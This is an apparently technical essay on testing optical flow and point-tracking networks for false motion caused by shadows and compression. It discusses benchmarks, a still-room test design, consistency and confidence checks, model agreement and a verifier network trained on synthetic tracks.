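Rendered clips from a different source can reveal weaknesses that held-out clips from the training source miss. PointOdyssey's rendered videos run to thousands of frames. Aydemir and colleagues report that the tracker BootsTAPNext had a position accuracy of only 9.9 on them, compared with 78.5 on the real clips of DAVIS. Held-out Kubric clips, at 24 frames each, are too short to reveal this weakness.

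### Labelled clips and degraded copies

Real clips with reference data test a network on real shadows, noise and compression, but they reveal a failure only if the reference covers the pixels where it occurs. Suppose a network predicts false motion on a patch that covers 2 per cent of every frame, and annotators have tracked 30 points at random positions. The chance that no point lies in the patch is 0.98³⁰, or 55 per cent. With about 150 points, the chance that at least one lies in the patch is 95 per cent. Human annotators also avoid blank surfaces, so a patch on a bare wall is even more likely to go unnoticed.

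Dense labels avoid this problem. Goyette, Jodoin and colleagues (2014) marked moving objects, background and shadow areas by hand in nearly 90,000 frames from 31 videos. A developer can run a segmentation network on these videos and count how many shadow pixels it marks as moving objects, separately from its other mistakes. The labels can also help test optical flow, since any motion predicted in a shadow area is false when the camera and the ground are still. But a network could do well on these 31 videos and still fail on a type of floor or light they don't include.

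RobustSpring compares predictions on clean and degraded copies of a clip, a method that needs no labels. A developer can compress a clip more heavily, run the network on both versions and report the share of pixels whose flow changes by more than one pixel. This catches sensitivity to compression but misses any false motion that is the same in both copies. That can happen when the "clean" copy came from a phone, because it already contains coding artifacts. The method is also poorly suited to shadows, because Oei and colleagues note that some lighting changes, such as a moving lamp, require rendering the scene again and can't be approximated by editing finished images.

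### Scenes with a known answer

In still scenes like FlowFactor's, the correct motion is known at every pixel, including the blank ones. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) proposed the simplest such test, the Zero-Flow test, which gives a network the same image twice. The networks' internal features varied across the image, and networks that work from coarse to fine resolution predicted large motion at the coarse levels, which the finer levels then had to correct. A network can pass this test and still fail on real video, because two identical frames don't differ in noise, compression or lighting.

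*A synthetic tubular image dataset with material correspondences and mechanical annotations* (2026) includes a rendered control in which neither the camera nor the scene moves. The flow network RAFT and two classical methods all predicted small motions in this control. When the camera stayed still but the surfaces deformed, RAFT's average error was between 0.04 and 0.05 pixels. So on clean renders, a current flow network's errors can be far smaller than the false motions that matter to a robot.

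Filming a real room would add what these tests lack. The following design is an illustration, not a published protocol.

1. Put a camera on a heavy tripod in a windowless room. Include a bare wall, a bookshelf, a chair and a patterned rug in the picture, and remove clocks, plants and screens. Lock the exposure, focus and white balance, and switch off stabilisation.
2. Record a minute of lossless video at 30 frames a second under a lamp that doesn't flicker.
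3. Encode the recording with H.264 at 8, 4, 2 and 1 megabits a second, with a keyframe every two seconds.
4. Make a second recording while a lamp outside the picture slides along a rail, so that the chair's shadow crosses the rug and the wall. Encode it in the same way.
5. Run the network on every pair of neighbouring frames in each version.

Any predicted motion is false, and comparing the versions indicates where it comes from.

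| Version | What changes between frames | Likely source of any additional false motion |
|---|---|---|
| One frame repeated | Nothing | The network itself |
| Steady lamp, lossless | Sensor noise | Noise |
| Steady lamp, H.264 | Noise and coding | Compression artifacts |
| Moving lamp, lossless | Noise, shadows and shading | Changes in light |
| Moving lamp, H.264 | All of these | Light and coding together |

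The last row matters because coding may erase the faint texture that would otherwise show that the wall under a shadow is still.

If the tripod moves slightly, some of the predicted motion is real. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel picture, a rotation of a tenth of a degree about the centre shifts the corners by 1.9 pixels. The median horizontal and vertical shifts are both zero, so subtracting them corrects nothing. *SNF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video of fixed-camera scenes, instead fits a shift, a rotation and a change of scale to the static part of the picture and subtracts the resulting motion at each pixel. In the still room, it would be safer to fit the same three quantities to printed markers on the wall in the lossless recording, using a separate matching method. Fitting them to the network's own flow could subtract some of the false motion that the test is meant to measure.

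The main figure to report is the share of pixels whose predicted motion exceeds 1 pixel. An average would hide small patches of large false motion, which a segmentation program is likely to mistake for objects. The share should be reported separately for blank areas, textured areas and pixels that the shadow crosses.

The share of pixels above the cut-off in the worst frame also belongs in the report. If one frame in 60 is a keyframe, and 30 per cent of pixels exceed the cut-off in each keyframe but none do in between, the share over the whole clip is only 0.5 per cent. A robot that checks every frame for obstacles would still stop every two seconds.

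The same clips can test other kinds of model. A point tracker should keep a grid of points in place for the whole minute, and a moving-object segmenter should produce no masks. A network that always predicts zero would also pass, so one more recording should include a patterned board that a motor moves a known distance per frame.

Good results would apply to one room, camera and encoder. The test also leaves out moving cameras and shadows attached to a walking person.

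### Checks on one network's output

Once a system is in use, the correct answer is usually unknown, so the checks have to rely on the predictions. The most common check for flow is forward-backward consistency, which Goli and colleagues use to discard pixels that don't return to their starting point. Writing f for the forward flow at a pixel and b for the backward flow at the place where it lands, a typical rule accepts the pixel if

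|f + b|² < α(|f|² + |b|²) + β

Common values are 0.01 for α and 0.5 for β. Suppose coding noise on a still wall gives a forward flow of 4 pixels to the right and a backward flow of 1 pixel to the left. The left-hand side is 9 and the right-hand side is 0.67, so the rule rejects the pixel. The rule allows larger mismatches when motion is fast. With a forward flow of 40 pixels to the right and a backward flow of 36 to the left, the left-hand side is 16 and the right-hand side is 29.5, so the pixel passes even though it ends up 4 pixels from its starting point.

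A shadow's edge passes a forward-backward consistency check if the network tracks it both forward and backward in time, and so does grain that a codec has copied steadily across a wall. During a camera pan, a frozen patch also passes if the estimated flow is zero in both directions, even though the surface moved across the frame.

These errors can spread when a program uses the check to select training data. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) describes a system that computes flow on video clips, applies a threshold of this kind and keeps only frames in which more than 85 per cent of pixels pass. It then groups passing pixels that move together and labels each group as an object. A shadow moving steadily across a floor could meet all these conditions and become a training example of an object.

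Some networks output a confidence with each prediction. SEA-RAFT, for example, outputs a spread that indicates how large its error is likely to be. In a simplified version of its training, the penalty at each pixel is

penalty = |e| / s + ln(2s)

Here e is the error and s is the spread. A small s increases the penalty for every error, while a large s adds a penalty even when the prediction is right. Over many similar pixels, the penalty is lowest when s equals their average error. SEA-RAFT's loss combines two such terms, one with a fixed spread for ordinary pixels and one with a spread that the network predicts for harder ones.

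In the earlier example of a blank patch that is motionless in 60 per cent of training cases, the network predicts zero displacement with an average error of 4 pixels, so it learns a spread of 4 pixels. The spread shows that the prediction is uncertain, which can't be seen from the displacement alone.

SEA-RAFT's spread describes errors on the training images, which may not resemble errors in use. A network that has learned from FlyingChairs to extend an outline's motion into blank areas may also have learned to give those areas a small spread. If it then extends a passer-by's motion into a bare wall, the spread there may be just as small. RobustSpring compares only the displacements, so it doesn't show how well SEA-RAFT's spread indicates errors on damaged images.

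A confidence output can also fail by varying too little. *LC-Flow* (2026) estimates flow and confidence from an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. At the two higher values of one training setting, the confidence map became almost uniform and no longer separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones. A program that discards flow below a fixed confidence would then keep or discard nearly all of it.

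Training networks to estimate their confidence on real video could remove the dependence on renders. *U²Flow* (2026) combines uncertainty estimation with label-free flow training. But if such a network estimates its error from how well brightness matches between frames, it will assign a low error when it mistakes a shadow moving across a blank floor for real motion, because the match is nearly perfect.

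The still-room clips can directly test any confidence output. If 5 per cent of pixels have false motion and the confidence output is perfect, discarding the 5 per cent with the lowest confidence removes all of them. If the output is useless, about 5 per cent of the remaining pixels still have false motion.

### Unfamiliar images and models that disagree

An out-of-distribution score measures how much an image differs from the training images. One common version computes how far a new image's internal network features lie from the average for the training images, relative to their typical variation. Raising an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold can catch a fogged lens, a very dark room or severe compression.

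An alarm threshold for unfamiliar frames is hard to choose when the network was trained on renders. Suppose rendered frames usually score between 6 and 14 for unfamiliarity, ordinary real frames between 22 and 38, and frames from a fogged lens around 60. A threshold of 14 raises an alarm on all real video. A threshold of 38 catches the fogged lens but passes a sunny corridor that scores 30, even if the network tracks every shadow on its floor. The network can also report false motion in an ordinary frame and none in an unfamiliar one, and a score for the whole frame doesn't show which pixels to distrust.

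Running several models and comparing their answers can locate a problem more precisely. If one flow network predicts 5 pixels of motion on a patch of wall and another predicts none, at least one is wrong there. Agreement can even provide an estimate of accuracy without labels. Suppose two programs mark patches as moving or still, and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of patches on which they agree is

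A = (1 − e)² + e²

If the programs agree on 82 per cent of patches, e is 10 per cent. The equation has a second solution, 90 per cent, which a developer can discard if the programs do better than guessing. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a general method for estimating the error rates of several observers, and researchers still work on related methods for neural networks.

Like a majority vote among trackers, the calculation is reliable only if the errors are independent. If both programs are wrong on the same 10 per cent of patches, they agree on every patch, and the equation gives an error rate of zero. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines labelled and unlabelled data, and even a few labelled frames of a still room could expose such shared mistakes.

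Adding a different kind of model can help detect a failure, but only if that model doesn't make the same error. A classical method that matches brightness isn't trained on rendered data, but it still follows a shadow across a blank floor because the flow equation attributes changes in brightness to motion.

### A verifier for point tracks

In a March 2026 paper, Aydemir and colleagues trained a verifier network to choose between trackers. It receives a video, a chosen point and several candidate tracks, and scores the reliability of each candidate in every frame. The point's position in each frame comes from the candidate with the highest score, so the final track can switch between trackers within a clip.

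To train it, they used 11,000 synthetic videos of 24 frames each, in which the true tracks are known. They made 6 to 12 faulty copies of each true track by adding a pixel of random noise and then a random selection of six larger errors:

- jitter of 2 to 4 pixels, smoothed over a few frames
- gradual drift, sometimes towards a neighbouring point
- a steadily growing offset of up to 64 pixels
- brief spikes of about 8 pixels
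- sudden jumps of up to 128 pixels
- replacement of the whole track with another point's track

The verifier compares the image around each candidate position with the image around the chosen point in the first frame. It then combines this evidence across frames, so a clear view of the point in one frame can help it score candidates in a frame where the view is unclear. It is trained to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the true position, but only in frames where the point is visible.

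For real videos, the candidates came from six existing trackers: Track-On2, BootsTAPIR, BootsTAPNext, Anthro-LocoTrack, AllTracker and CoTracker3. According to Aydemir and colleagues' slides, the verifier's position accuracy was 4.7 points higher than a randomly chosen tracker's and 1.8 points higher than the best single tracker's. The slides don't show how these figures were averaged.

The paper gives exact scores for a version with four of the trackers (Track-On2, BootsTAPNext, BootsTAPIR and CoTracker3) and compares it with simple rules. The table shows position accuracy on four real benchmarks.

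| Method | EgoPoints | RoboTAP | Kinetics | DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four trackers alone | 61.7 | 80.5 | 70.6 | 79.9 |
| Candidate closest to a steady path | 54.0 | 78.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| Candidate closest to the others | 61.8 | 81.8 | 70.4 | 80.5 |
| Geometric median of the candidates | 60.1 | 81.7 | 70.3 | 80.6 |
| Verifier | 64.8 | 82.8 | 71.2 | 80.8 |

The scores in the top row come from a separate comparison that mostly uses published results, so small differences from the other rows mean little. Choosing the smoothest path did worst, presumably because real objects and hand-held cameras change speed. Choosing the candidate closest to the others worked almost as well as the verifier on DAVIS but scored 3 points lower than the verifier on EgoPoints, where most trackers may more often be wrong at the same time.

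Aydemir and colleagues also scored a perfect selector, which uses the true position to pick the closest candidate in every frame. It did much better than any single tracker on all four benchmarks, especially EgoPoints. They show its scores only in a chart, separate from the verifier's, and give no figure for the gap between their scores.

Part of that gap may be impossible to close. Suppose each of six trackers lands within a pixel of the true position in half of all frames, independently and at random. At least one tracker would then be within a pixel in 98 per cent of frames (1 − 0.5⁶), and a perfect selector would always choose it. But the image may contain nothing that a real selector could use to identify that tracker.

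The verifier's choices also served as pseudo-labels for fine-tuning Track-On2 on 4,864 real videos. The next table gives position accuracy before and after fine-tuning, including on two rendered benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPoints (real) | 61.7 | 67.3 | 5.6 |
| RoboTAP (real) | 80.5 | 82.6 | 2.1 |
| Kinetics (real) | 69.3 | 71.0 | 1.7 |
| DAVIS (real) | 79.9 | 80.3 | 0.4 |
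| PointOdyssey (rendered) | 45.1 | 53.4 | 8.3 |
| Dynamic Replica (rendered) | 74.5 | 75.1 | 0.6 |

The largest gain was on rendered video, so fine-tuning did more than adapt the tracker to real images. EgoPoints and PointOdyssey both have very long videos, which suggests that the tracker mainly got better at following points for a long time. The fine-tuning clips were 48 frames long, twice the length of the Kubric clips, which may have contributed.

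Aydemir and colleagues don't report results for Track-On2 fine-tuned the same way on tracks from randomly chosen trackers. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the verifier's choices and how much from training on real videos with any reasonable pseudo-labels.

### Why a checker trained on renders might transfer

A verifier trained on renders may lose less accuracy on real video than a tracker trained on renders, partly because its task is easier. A tracker has to find a point among all the positions in a frame, while the verifier compares a few candidates. The errors it is trained on are also changes to coordinates, and a track that drifts 64 pixels off a cup ends up on the wrong thing in either a rendered or a real kitchen.

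The verifier also benefited indirectly from real video. It uses a frozen image encoder from CoTracker3, whose public versions had already been trained on real clips. Five of the six trackers that supply its candidates had also been trained on some real footage. During training, Aydemir and colleagues altered the rendered clips with blur, colour changes and JPEG compression. They didn't test the verifier with an encoder that had never been trained on real images, which would show how much of the transfer depends on the encoder's training on such images.

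The real benchmarks are evidence that the verifier transfers to the kinds of points people annotate, which mostly lie on prominent, textured objects. On a blank wall, the image around every candidate looks the same, so comparing candidates gives the verifier little information. A shadow could even mislead it. If the chosen point lies on a floor at the edge of a shadow, a track that follows the shadow keeps that edge in view and looks more like the starting point than the correct track, which soon shows plain floor. Synthetic videos with moving shadows could teach the verifier to reject such false tracks, but neither the paper nor the slides report a test of this.

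The scores can't show that every candidate is wrong, because they only rank the candidates against one another and always add up to 1. If one candidate is 0.5 pixels from the true position and another is 2 pixels away, the training target for the closer one is 99.3 per cent. The target is the same if they are 30 and 31.5 pixels away. A high score therefore means only that a track is better than the others, and a robot would need a separate check of whether the track is good enough to act on.
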